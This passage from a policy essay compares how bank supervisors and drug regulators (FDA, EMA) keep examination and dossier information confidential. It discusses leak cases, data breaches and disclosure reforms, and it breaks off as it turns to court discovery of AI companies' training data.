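An examiner who reveals the names of a bank's borrowers, or the collateral for their loans, without permission can go to prison for up to a year. Someone who takes confidential documents may also be charged with stealing government property, which carries up to ten years in prison if the documents are worth more than $1,000. These laws don't cover every careless remark, and the one-year maximum for revealing borrowers' details is far below the five years that census researchers face.

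The agencies can impose civil fines on banks and the people who work for them, order a bank to improve its controls, and bar individuals from the industry, sometimes for life.

In 2004, Congress restricted where bank examiners can work after they leave their agency. A senior examiner who had continuing, broad responsibility for a bank for at least two of their last twelve months at the agency may not take pay from that bank for a year after leaving. The ban includes consulting directly on the bank's affairs, so a former examiner may join a consultancy or an investment bank at once but must stay off the examined bank's business during that year. No waiting period can erase what the examiner remembers, and a year may be too short for knowledge of a bank's weaknesses to become outdated.

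### Goldman Sachs and the leaked documents

Rohit Bansal was an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York from 2007 to March 2014. In July 2014 he joined Goldman Sachs, which advised other banks on their dealings with regulators. According to *Goldman Sachs fined $50 million in ‘revolving-door’ case*, the New York Fed's ethics office had told him in writing not to work on matters involving one bank he had overseen, a Goldman client, until February 2015. He passed the notice on to Goldman, but Goldman assigned him to that client.

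Bansal also got about 35 confidential documents from a former colleague still at the New York Fed, whom the magazine *CFO* named as Jason Gross. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Coughs Up $50M Over Doc Leak* gives the dates as August and September 2014. The scheme ended when Bansal shared confidential material with colleagues at Goldman and the firm's compliance staff found out. Goldman fired Bansal and reported the matter.

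New York State's financial regulator fined Goldman $50 million in 2015. Goldman admitted that it had failed to supervise Bansal properly. Courthouse News reported that the bank also agreed that for three years it would not take on new consulting work requiring access to the state's confidential banking information.

The Federal Reserve (2016) fined Goldman another $36.3 million for using and disclosing CSI without authority. Mont (2016) reported that Goldman staff had put the information in presentations to clients and prospective clients. The Federal Reserve also found that the firm's policies and training had been inadequate since at least 2012, two years before Bansal arrived, according to American Banker's *Fed hits Goldman with $36M penalty over supervisory leak*.

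The Board brought a separate case against Joseph Jiampietro, a managing director at Goldman. His lawyer called the allegations "demonstrably false," as quoted in Ingram's *Fed penalizes Goldman Sachs for use of confidential data*. The case began on August 2, 2016, according to an administrative decision published by the Office of Financial Institution Adjudication (2021). The Board didn't bar Jiampietro from banking until April 2022. By then, it had ended its enforcement action against Goldman (Nicodemus, 2021).

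Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty to misdemeanour theft of government property and received probation. Goldman's two fines total $86.3 million, less than one day of the firm's net revenue in 2015. The fines were probably too small to deter a big bank, though the convictions and the lifetime ban may well deter its staff.

Stronger computer security might have made the documents harder to copy, but Gross already had access to them. The New York Fed had also correctly spotted Bansal's conflict of interest, but it relied on Goldman to respect the restriction, even though Goldman stood to profit from ignoring it.

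### Intruders in the OCC's mailboxes

In February 2025 the OCC discovered that someone had used an administrator's account to get into its staff's email. It told Congress in April that the emails included highly sensitive information about the financial condition of banks. Bloomberg reported that the intruders had been reading about 100 officials' email since mid-2023. JPMorgan Chase and BNY, two of the country's largest banks, then cut back what they sent the OCC electronically, according to Bloomberg.

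The CSI rules were of little use against the intruders because they govern only people who may lawfully hold a document. Banks had secured their own systems but, at examiners' request, sent copies of their data to a system they couldn't inspect. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, makes this complaint in *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026). Once data leaves a bank, the bank can no longer see who opens it, copies it or passes it on.

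The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC responded on July 16, 2026, with their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach*. It covers "highly sensitive information", such as network diagrams, detailed results of penetration tests (simulated attacks on a bank's systems), technical details of security weaknesses, and plans for replacing senior staff. Banks may identify such material at the start of an examination. Examiners then discuss it with the bank and decide whether to read it at the bank, view it on the bank's systems, or accept a redacted version or a summary.

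Reading a document in place leaves fewer copies for a thief to find. It also leaves the examiner with less evidence if the bank later changes the document or disputes what it said. If the bank runs the viewing system, it can also record which pages the examiner opened. The agencies have therefore kept the right to take a copy when they need one for the supervisory record. The FDIC (2026) stresses that the agencies will have access to the information "at all times during an examination".

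The agencies also promised to tell banks about a serious breach within 72 hours, but banks have no legal means of enforcing this. The period starts only once an agency has reasonable grounds to believe a compromise has occurred and has worked out which banks it affects, which could take weeks. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) contrasts this promise with the binding rule that banks must report serious incidents to their regulators within 36 hours.

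### Does secrecy buy candour and prevent runs?

In a proposal to loosen the rules, the OCC (2026) gives two main reasons for keeping examinations secret. The first is to encourage candour, since banks would otherwise be wary of sharing information that could turn the public against them, and examiners would hesitate to criticise a bank if their words might reach its customers. The second is to avoid bank runs, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money because they fear that others will do so first, and which can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived.

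Candour matters less for documents, which examiners can demand and a bank can't lie about without committing a crime, than for things examiners wouldn't think to ask about, such as a manager's private doubts about a risk model or a deal that hasn't reached the books. Nobody has measured how much secrecy increases candour. A proper test would need similar banks whose examinations are public, and there aren't any.

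The evidence about bank runs is better, but mixed. In 1932, newspapers began printing the names of banks that had borrowed from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal rescue agency. Sriya Anbil, an economist at the Federal Reserve, later found that the named banks lost more deposits than borrowers whose names stayed secret.

But the agencies already publish some bad news. Since 1989 they have had to release their final enforcement orders, which the CSI rules exempt from secrecy. In May 2009, during a financial crisis, the Federal Reserve published the results of tests on the 19 largest US bank holding companies and announced that ten of them needed a total of about $75 billion in extra capital. No run followed, but the Treasury had promised to supply any capital that investors wouldn't. Depositors would have no such assurance if a secret list of unfixed problems suddenly became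 public.

Silicon Valley Bank is the hardest case for defenders of secrecy. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for about $100 billion more on the morning of March 10, when regulators closed the bank. The Federal Reserve's review, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. In late 2021, more than a year before the run, examiners had criticised the bank's planning for a loss of funding.

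Depositors had seen none of this, so a leaked examination report didn't cause the run. The bank's published accounts were alarming enough, showing losses of about $15 billion on bonds it hadn't yet sold, nearly as much as all its shareholders' equity. Keeping examinations secret can't prevent a run when the public accounts give depositors a reason to panic.

If the findings had been published, large depositors might have left gradually in 2022, which would have pushed the bank to raise capital while it still could, or they might have left all at once and brought the bank down a year earlier. Because the findings were secret, investors and depositors couldn't press the bank to fix its problems, and the job fell to the supervisors alone. Barr's review concluded that the supervisors had been too slow to make the bank act. Outsiders could judge the supervisors' work only after the bank had failed,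 when the Federal Reserve released many of the examination documents along with the review.

### The Segarra recordings

A supervisor may also be too lenient because its examiners come to see things as the bank does, a problem known as capture. Secrecy makes capture hard to detect, and the best-known evidence of it comes from an examiner who broke the rules.

The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, in October 2011 and assigned her to its team at Goldman Sachs. Segarra examined how the firm handled conflicts of interest and concluded that it had no company-wide policy on them. Her superiors disagreed and pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in September 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts.

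One set of recordings concerned a deal in which Goldman helped the Spanish bank Santander appear better capitalised. The senior New York Fed official at Goldman called it "legal but shady", but the examiners still questioned Goldman gently. One of them worried that a tougher approach would discourage the firm from telling them about such deals in future. That examiner thought a bank's candour depended on restraint as well as secrecy, whereas the argument for confidentiality usually assumes that secrecy is enough.

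The New York Fed said it "categorically" rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision, and that it had fired Segarra only for poor performance. Goldman said it did have a conflicts policy, and that Segarra had applied to the firm for jobs three times without success. A federal judge had already dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, without a trial of the facts. At a Senate hearing in November 2014, William Dudley, then president of the New York Fed, compared a supervisor to a fire warden whose job is to keep the building from burning down, and rejected the idea that a supervisor should act like a police officer.

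The recordings can't settle whether Segarra deserved to lose her job, because she chose which meetings to record and journalists chose which minutes to broadcast. But her general complaint has independent support. In 2009 Dudley asked David Beim, a Columbia professor, to find out why the New York Fed had missed the risks that led to the financial crisis. Beim's confidential report described a culture of deference to banks and a fear of speaking up, and some of the staff he interviewed talked openly about capture. The public learned of the report only because a commission investigating the crisis later released it.

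Rotating examiners every few years limits how close they can get to one bank. It does little to change a habit of deference that examiners share with their colleagues and managers, and outsiders who might notice the habit aren't allowed to see the work.

### Looser rules in 2025 and 2026

The OCC and the FDIC now think the rules on confidential supervisory information (CSI) protect too much. The FDIC's board approved a proposal on June 25, 2026. It would replace most of the agency's current provisions, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026). The OCC followed with its own proposal on August 3. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) explains that both would let banks share CSI with affiliates, service providers and possible merger partners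 without asking for approval each time. The public could comment on both proposals until October 5.

The OCC's plan would bring it closer to the Federal Reserve's existing rule in some respects and go beyond it in others:

| Who wants to see a bank's CSI | Federal Reserve rule | Current OCC rule | OCC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | Allowed for business purposes | Limited | Allowed |
| Lawyers and auditors | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, with new conditions |
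| Other contractors | Allowed under a written agreement, with a log | Some consultants | Allowed for US companies under a confidentiality agreement, with a log |
| Possible merger partners | With permission | With permission | Up to three, during serious negotiations |
| Candidates for top jobs | With permission | With permission | One at a time for each post, if the board of directors agrees |
| The public | Not normally | Not normally | On request after 25 years, with exceptions |

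The case for telling merger partners is strong. A buyer who doesn't know about a bank's problems may be unable to fix them, and the OCC admits that the current ban tempts companies to evade it. The proposed safeguards are fairly strict. For example, the buyer would have to sign a confidentiality agreement and give up any claim against the OCC over errors in the information.

Every additional person who reads confidential supervisory information (CSI) could leak it, and the Goldman case showed how valuable it is to people who advise banks. The OCC hesitated to let parent companies pass CSI on because it doesn't supervise them and would struggle to check whether they followed the conditions. Trade associations could also receive anonymised CSI for research or lobbying, according to Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References*.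 A bank may still be identifiable without its name if the details are distinctive enough.

The OCC would also delete its rule's reference to criminal penalties. It says the threat discourages lawful sharing, and that recent court decisions have made prosecutions for stealing government property less certain when the property is confidential information. Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty to stealing government property. The OCC could still refer a case to prosecutors, but expects to do so only in extraordinary circumstances. Civil penalties would remain, and were always the likelier punishment for a bank. But an examiner's friend with no career in banking has less reason to fear a ban from the industry.

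The American Bankers Association, a trade group, wants the agencies to coordinate so that banks don't face conflicting disclosure rules, its ABA Banking Journal reported in October 2026. The OCC and the Federal Reserve often both supervise a bank that has a national charter and a parent company. The OCC's exemptions wouldn't release such a bank from the Federal Reserve's restrictions.

The agencies are also changing what examiners look for. On August 27, 2026, the OCC and the FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limit how far back they can look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Michelle Bowman, who leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, told Congress in June that a review had identified many past findings about paperwork and procedure that did not point to threats to a bank's safety (Bowman,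 2026). She argues that these findings distracted banks and examiners from serious risks.

The case of Silicon Valley Bank partly supports both sides of that dispute. The bank received a list of 31 findings and still didn't deal with its most dangerous weaknesses in time. But examiners had also criticised its poor risk management, and examiners who wait for a problem to show up in the accounts may find it too late.

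The agencies have also proposed replacing subjective judgements of management in the CAMELS ratings with measurable factors. Banks want them to go further and perhaps drop the management rating, according to Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'*. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether these changes make the ratings more accurate, because the scores are still secret.

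## How drug regulators review secret dossiers

Drug regulators keep their reviews secret at first, but once they approve a drug, they publish much of their reasoning, including their criticisms of the company's evidence. They still withhold how the company makes the drug. Bank examiners, by contrast, keep most of their findings secret even after an examination ends.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug. The company has to prove that the drug is safe and effective, which gives the agency strong leverage over the company. Unlike a bank, which is already in business when the examiners arrive, a drug company earns nothing from a new product until the FDA approves it.

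### What the company submits

Suppose a company applies to sell a migraine drug it has tested on several thousand patients. The application follows an international format with five parts: administrative forms and the proposed label, summaries, chemistry and manufacturing, laboratory and animal studies, and trials in people. The report on a single large trial can run to thousands of pages.

The company also sends each patient's trial data, with every visit, test result and side effect listed under a code number instead of a name. For every patient who died during a trial, or left it because of a side effect, the company must include the complete form that the trial doctors filled in.

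The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. For a new active ingredient, it then aims to reach a decision within ten months, or six if the drug promises a major improvement. Doctors, statisticians, chemists and toxicologists write separate reviews. The company pays for much of this through a fee, about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year for an application with clinical data.

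### Recalculating the results

FDA statisticians use the patient-level files to rerun the company's main analyses and try others. For example, the migraine company might report that 75 percent of 200 patients improved on the drug, compared with 60 percent of 200 on a placebo. If the drug did nothing, a gap that wide would arise only about three times in a thousand.

The files show that the company counted only patients who finished the trial. On the drug, 160 finished and 120 of them improved. On the placebo, 180 finished and 108 improved. A reviewer who counts everyone who dropped out as a failure gets

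120 ÷ 200 = 60% on the drug, and 108 ÷ 200 = 54% on the placebo

The gap has shrunk from 15 points to 6, and chance alone would produce one that large more than a fifth of the time. The reviewer's assumption may be too harsh, since some patients may have left because they moved house. With the individual records, the reviewer can look up why each person left and test several assumptions. With only a company's summary, the reviewer can make only the comparisons that the company chose to allow.

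Few drug regulators routinely review patient-level data. Reviewers at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the FDA's counterpart in the European Union, have traditionally worked from companies' own reports, and the EMA began a pilot with patient-level data only in 2022.

### Checking the data against the clinic's records

A statistician can't tell from a data file whether a patient existed. The FDA therefore sends inspectors to some of the clinics that ran the trials, often those that enrolled the most patients or reported unusual results. They compare the submitted data with medical charts, consent forms and laboratory reports. Other inspectors visit the factory to see whether the company makes the drug as its application describes.

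The case of the antibiotic Ketek shows that inspections can catch fraud, and that secrecy can keep the findings from being used. Ketek's maker, which became part of Sanofi-Aventis, tested the drug's safety in a trial of more than 24,000 patients. An FDA inspector visited the doctor who had enrolled the most patients, over 400, and found fraud, including invented patients. The doctor went to prison for 57 months. Inspectors also found serious violations at other busy sites.

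In January 2003 the FDA presented the trial to an advisory committee of outside experts without mentioning any of this. The committee voted 11 to 1 for approval, and it voted on evidence that the FDA's own inspectors knew to be unsound. The FDA later explained that it could not discuss a pending investigation in public. It says it did not rely on the trial when it approved Ketek in 2004. David Ross, who had reviewed the drug at the agency, published an account of the episode in 2007.

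Inspection findings have gone undisclosed in cases other than Ketek. Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, reported in 2015 on 57 published trials in which FDA inspectors had found significant problems at one or more sites. The problems included false information in 22 of the trials. Only three of the 78 articles published from the 57 trials mentioned what the inspectors had found.

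### The law on trade secrets

Several overlapping rules govern what FDA staff may reveal. Section 331(j) of Title 21 of the US Code makes it a crime to reveal, or use for one's own advantage, "any method or process which as a trade secret is entitled to protection" if it was learned through the FDA's official powers. Staff may still share the information within their department, with Congress, and with courts in cases under the same law. A first offence carries up to a year in prison. The separate Trade Secrets Act covers a wider range of business information. Federal employees who break it face up to a year in prison and lose their jobs.

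The FDA's regulation 21 CFR 20.61 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A trade secret is a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device used to make a product, with a direct link to production. Confidential commercial information is valuable business information that its owner customarily keeps private. A recipe for the migraine pill is a trade secret. Trial results are not, because nobody uses them to make the pill, but they can qualify as confidential commercial information.

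In 2019 the US Supreme Court made that broader protection easier to claim. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case about food-stamp sales, it held that a business can claim the protection for information it actually and customarily keeps private, at least where the government has promised to keep it private too. The business does not have to prove that releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm.

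A further regulation, 21 CFR 314.430, sets a timetable for new drugs:

| Stage | What the FDA may release |
|---|---|
| Before anyone has announced the application | Nothing, not even that it exists |
| After an announcement but before approval | No data, except a summary for a specific public discussion |
| After approval | Reviews, a summary of the safety and effectiveness data, most correspondence |
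| Once the FDA could approve a generic copy | Remaining safety and effectiveness data on request, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Normally never | Manufacturing methods, exact formulas, production and sales figures |

The exception to secrecy before a drug is approved exists mainly for advisory committees. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) lets the commissioner decide whether to use it, so the rules gave the committee in the Ketek case no right to a fuller account.

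### Who may review an application

FDA reviewers must file financial disclosure reports. They, their spouses and their young children may not own shares in a company that makes at least a tenth of its sales from products the FDA regulates. A criminal statute also bars federal employees from working on any matter that affects their own finances or the finances of a company they are discussing a job with.

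The limits are looser once a reviewer leaves. A former reviewer may never represent a company before the government on an application they personally worked on, but may take a job at that company the next day and advise it behind the scenes. Senior bank examiners, by contrast, must wait a year before taking pay from a bank they oversaw. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, of Oregon Health & Science University, traced cancer and blood-disease reviewers who worked at the FDA between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who had left, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies.

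Only secrecy laws and their own consciences stop former reviewers who join drug companies from using what they read in competitors' dossiers. Their moves don't prove that anyone leaked or went easy on a future employer, since drug companies are natural employers for people with this training.

### How a supplier keeps its process from its own customer

A drug company often buys ingredients from a supplier that wants to keep its manufacturing process secret from customers. The company has to show the FDA that its active ingredient is pure and consistent, but the supplier has the evidence. A drug master file lets the supplier give that evidence only to the FDA.

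The supplier first describes its process, equipment, tests and impurities in a file that it sends directly to the FDA. The agency assigns the file a number but doesn't approve or reject it at this point. It reviews the contents only when a drug application depends on them.

Next, the supplier writes a letter authorising the FDA to consult the file when it reviews the migraine drug. It sends the letter to the FDA and a copy to the migraine company, which puts the copy in its application. The supplier must also keep a list of everyone it has authorised. If it limits an authorisation to particular products, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires the list to name them. Authorisation gives the customer no right to read the file.

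An FDA chemist then reads the application and the master file together. If the chemist finds a fault in the secret process, the agency sends the details to the supplier and tells the migraine company only that the file has deficiencies. The company can't get approval until the supplier fixes them.

If the supplier later wants to change the process, it must update the file and warn its authorised customers beforehand so that they can amend their applications. One file can serve dozens of customers without any of them seeing it. The FDA may also inspect the supplier's factory.

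In the European version, the supplier splits its file into an open part and a closed part. The customer receives the open part, which contains the information it needs to take responsibility for the medicine. Only regulators receive the closed part, which details the manufacturing process. The American rules also leave the customer responsible for the finished product, so customers usually negotiate for some technical information and test what they buy.

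Drug companies that buy an ingredient made by a secret process may not know what to test it for. Around 2012, Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese supplier, changed how it made valsartan, an ingredient in blood-pressure pills. The new process produced small amounts of NDMA, a probable carcinogen. Nobody raised the alarm until 2018, when companies in many countries had to recall their pills. The FDA said that neither regulators nor the industry had fully understood how NDMA could form in that process, so the customers' chemists might have missed the problem even if they had seen the process. But when a process is secret, fewer people have a chance to notice what is wrong with it.

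### What the FDA publishes after approval

The FDA must post its "action package" within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. The package contains the reviews by the agency's doctors, statisticians and other specialists, and a summary that describes disagreements within the team and how the agency resolved them. The FDA removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information before posting the package.

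Outside researchers use these reviews to find trials that companies never published. *Methods for the Drug Effectiveness Review Project* describes this as a routine step in comparing drugs, and warns that the FDA has sometimes posted documents late. In 2008, Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA reviewer, and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with journal articles about the same trials. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51 percent. Companies or their researchers had published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared in a journal, and 11 appeared in a form that Turner's team thought made them look positive. As a result, 94 percent of the trials in the journals appeared positive.

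An agency can expose a misleading public record without releasing patient data or manufacturing secrets. But readers still have to trust its reviewers, because the FDA doesn't post the patient-level files and posts few of the companies' own trial reports. In 2018 it invited the makers of up to nine newly approved drugs to let it publish large parts of those reports, but only Janssen took part.

Redaction is slow work. In 2021 a group of doctors and scientists sued for the FDA's records on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, which the agency estimated at more than 329,000 pages. The FDA offered to process 500 pages a month:

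329,000 ÷ 500 = 658 months, or about 55 years

A federal judge in Texas ordered the FDA to release 55,000 pages a month instead, enough to get through the same documents in six months. The agency had to divert staff and hire contractors to keep up.

### Companies propose and the EMA decides

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) makes companies do the first round of redaction. Under its Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, it publishes the clinical reports that companies submit, whether or not it recommends the medicine. A company sends the EMA a copy with its proposed redactions marked, and explains how disclosing each passage it considers commercially confidential would harm its legitimate economic interests. The EMA accepts or rejects each proposal. A company that still objects can ask the EU's General Court to block publication.

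The policy has different rules for personal data, because a patient with a rare disease may be identifiable from an age, a country and a date. Companies must anonymize the reports, and readers must promise not to try to identify anyone.

In the first year of publication, from October 2016, the EMA released about 1.3 million pages on 50 medicines. It rejected most of the commercial redactions that companies proposed, and only 0.01 percent of the pages had any. The figure is so low partly because most manufacturing information is in a different part of the application, which the EMA doesn't publish.

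Staff shortages later hampered the policy, since the EMA had to check every redaction that companies proposed. The agency suspended the policy in 2018 as it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam after the Brexit vote, made an exception for COVID-19 products, and restarted publication in stages from September 2023.

The EMA also publishes its refusals. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills News, it releases a short explanation on the Friday after the meeting where its experts vote, and full documentation two weeks after the European Commission's final decision.

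### The PTC Therapeutics judgment

EU law also lets anyone request a document that the EMA holds. In 2015 a drug company asked for a report on a trial of Translarna, PTC Therapeutics' drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The EMA decided to release it after removing some passages, such as details of how PTC had measured the drug in patients' blood. PTC sued to keep the whole report secret.

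PTC argued that the law should presume such reports confidential, as EU courts had allowed for some other types of file. It said that a rival could use the report to plan its own trials, and that the report as a whole was valuable even if individual passages looked harmless. Advocate General Gerard Hogan, one of the court's advisers, largely agreed and recommended such a presumption.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected PTC's appeal on January 22, 2020. It held that an EU body doesn't have to apply a general presumption of confidentiality, even where one exists, and may examine the document itself instead. A company that wants a passage withheld must explain specifically how its release would harm the company. The risk must be reasonably foreseeable and more than hypothetical, and PTC hadn't shown such a risk for the passages the EMA planned to release.

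The judgment concerned requests for documents, but its reasoning also supports Policy 0070, which provides for publication without a request. The judgment also leaves European companies in a weaker position than American ones after *Argus Leader*, since an American company can prevent disclosure by showing that it keeps the information private. PTC's point about the road map is still serious, because it is difficult to explain the harm passage by passage when it comes from the passages in combination.

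### Protection that survives disclosure

Data exclusivity also protects a company, even after its trial results become public. For a fixed period, the regulator may not use the company's evidence to approve a competitor's copy.

A generic drug maker relies on the FDA's earlier finding that the original drug works and shows that its own pill delivers the same ingredient to the body in the same way, so it doesn't repeat the original trials. The FDA can't accept such an application for five years after it approves a new active ingredient, or four if the generic maker challenges a patent. If the FDA approved the migraine drug in January 2027, a generic maker would normally have to wait until January 2032 to apply. Biological medicines, such as antibodies, get 12 years before the FDA can approve a copy. In the EU, a generic maker must wait eight years after the original is approved to refer to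 its data, and ten years to sell a copy. Patents are separate from these waiting periods and may last longer.

A rival that reads a thousand-page trial report therefore still can't rely on it in a quick application. The rival would have to run its own trials, which cost far more than the report could save. So disclosing trial data does less damage than disclosing a manufacturing process, which a competitor could start using at once.

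Data exclusivity has gaps. A rival can still learn from a published report which dose failed, or design a better trial of a similar drug. Exclusivity also binds regulators only in places that have adopted it, so someone might use a published report to support an application in a country that hasn't. The EMA makes readers promise not to use its reports this way anywhere, but it would struggle to enforce that promise on another continent. And exclusivity begins only with approval, so a company whose drug the FDA has rejected doesn't have it yet.

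### What companies leave out about rejections

When the FDA decides it can't approve an application in its present form, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. Until 2025 it generally kept these letters secret unless the drug later won approval. Companies could describe the letters to investors and patients however they liked, within the limits of securities law.

Peter Lurie and colleagues, then at the FDA, had a rare chance to compare the agency's letters not approving drugs with the companies' press releases. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (*The BMJ*, 2015) covers all 61 applications that first received such a letter from the FDA's drug center between August 2008 and June 2013. The researchers split the letters and press releases into separate statements, sorted these by subject, and checked which matched. A press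 release matched if it covered the same issue, even if it didn't give the FDA's full criticism.

The companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters. For 13 others, the press release matched nothing in the letter, which is 26 percent of the 50 releases. The letters contained 687 statements, and the companies' releases matched 93 of them, or 14 percent:

| What the FDA had written | Total | Matched in a press release |
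|---|---|---|
| Statements about effectiveness | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters that called for a new trial of safety or effectiveness | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters that reported more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

No company released the letter itself, as Doshi (2015), in *The BMJ Today*, pointed out.

Karst and Torrente (2015), in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, attacked the study on behalf of a sceptical industry. The two lawyers objected that it didn't show how many of the 687 statements mattered to investors, or how many of the companies had to report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They also called it advocacy by an agency that had wanted to publish the letters since 2010. The objection about importance weakens the 14 percent figure, because an average letter contained 11 statements and a company may reasonably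 leave minor ones out of a press release. But it doesn't excuse leaving out extra deaths, or a new trial that could delay a drug for years.

FDA researchers later found that companies disclosed even less at an earlier stage. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, studied 103 letters in which the agency declined to review an application. Companies announced only 16 of the letters and disclosed 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons for refusing.

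### The FDA starts publishing its rejection letters

On July 10, 2025, the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters online. It cited Lurie's study, saying companies had avoided mentioning 85 percent of its concerns about safety and effectiveness. The study's table gives 52 matches out of 341 such statements. All the letters concerned drugs the FDA had since approved, and Wicks and Butler (2025) noted in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* that most were already public in the action packages.

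The FDA made a larger change in September, when it released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. It said it would remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details, but keep the companies' names.

The FDA did so without changing 21 CFR 314.430, which forbids it to release data from an application before approval. Lurie now runs the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group that wants the letters published. In *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2026), CSPI recommends changing the regulation and concedes that a new statute may be necessary.

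In April 2026, an unnamed drug company challenged the FDA's practice of publishing these letters in a petition filed through the law firm Covington & Burling. *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026) summarises the petition. The firm had examined 127 published letters for unapproved drugs and said that at least 36 revealed applications that nobody had announced, and that four exposed competitively sensitive details about clinical deficiencies. The company formally asked only for the kind of notice that 21 CFR 20.61 provides when someone requests a company's records under the Freedom of Information Act. That rule lets the company object before release and gives it a few days to go to court. The FDA gave no such notice before publishing the letters.

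The petition is strongest on that point, because a company shouldn't have less chance to protect a secret when the FDA publishes a document on its own initiative than when someone requests it. The petition also claims that notice would save the FDA work. That is doubtful, as Dickos and Butler observe, since the agency would still have to propose redactions and then argue about them.

The FDA paused publication of drug rejection letters that April and confirmed the pause only in July. Days later it posted 14 more letters (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*, 2026). The government's regulatory agenda that month included a planned rule that would give the agency clear authority to publish the letters (Eglovitch, *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*, 2026). On November 12, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*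 (Liu, 2026) described an apparent second pause. But later that month the FDA posted two letters it had sent to Summit and Capricor (Hobbs, *Watchdog Wednesday*, 2026).

Whether regulators publish may depend as much on resources as on law. Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, favoured publication but didn't go ahead with it. He later wrote, "Issue for us was never industry objections; it was FDA resources," as quoted in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*.

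Publishing the rejection letters seems to have changed what companies say. Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* said that companies now give more detail about rejections. Nobody has yet repeated Lurie's count on the new announcements, though it would be easy now that outsiders can read the letters.

### A chemist who traded on approvals

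Cheng Yi Liang had worked as a chemist at the FDA since 1996. His job gave him a password to the agency's tracking system for drug applications, which let him see how reviews were going before the public could. From 2007 to 2011, he bought companies' shares before good news and bet against them before bad news. The SEC counted at least 27 announcements, involving 19 companies, and put his profits and avoided losses at more than $3.7 million.

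In January 2011, for example, Liang read about the review of Viibryd, an antidepressant made by Clinical Data, and bought more than 46,000 of the company's shares. The FDA announced the drug's approval on a Friday evening. The share price rose by about two thirds the following Monday, and Liang sold all his shares for a profit of about $380,000.

The ban on owning drug shares didn't stop Liang, because it depends on employees to report what they own. He traded through accounts in other people's names, including his mother's, and left them off his disclosure forms. Investigators caught him by matching his trades to the system's records of what he had opened, and by installing screenshot software on his office computer. He pleaded guilty to securities fraud and making false statements, and in March 2012 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

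He didn't need to copy anything, because the valuable information in each file was whether the FDA would approve the drug. Checking outgoing documents would not have caught him. The FDA could have let fewer people see the status of each application, or looked sooner for staff who opened files they had no reason to read.

### The break-in at the EMA

On December 9, 2020, while it was reviewing the first COVID-19 vaccines, the EMA announced that it had suffered a cyberattack. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech said that intruders had read documents from their vaccine application on an EMA server. Moderna later said the same about documents from its application. As in the OCC break-in, the intruders breached the regulator's systems, not the companies'.

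The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in March 2021, citing unnamed sources, that Russian intelligence had got past the European Medicines Agency's two-step login and kept access for more than a month. The agency hasn't confirmed who was responsible.

In January 2021 some of the stolen material appeared online, including emails from November 2020 in which EMA staff worried about the quality of Pfizer's vaccine. According to *The BMJ*, which received a set of the documents, the share of intact RNA, the vaccine's active ingredient, had fallen from about 78 percent in trial batches to 55 percent in some commercial ones. New batches were at 70 to 75 percent, according to a later email. The EMA authorised the vaccine on December 21 after the companies answered its questions.

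The EMA said that the individual emails the thieves released were genuine, but that someone had selected and combined messages from different people and added titles. It warned that the result could damage trust in vaccines. Readers could check some of the material, because the public assessment report that the EMA issued after authorising the vaccine discussed the drop in RNA quality. But they couldn't check the emails against the full manufacturing file, which the EMA keeps secret.

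## Court-ordered inspection of training data and chat logs

A company sued in the United States may have to open its files to the people suing it, much as banks and drug companies open theirs to public agencies. During discovery, the stage before trial, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other if the demand is proportional to the needs of the case. Authors and newspapers have used discovery to inspect the training data and chat logs of AI companies.

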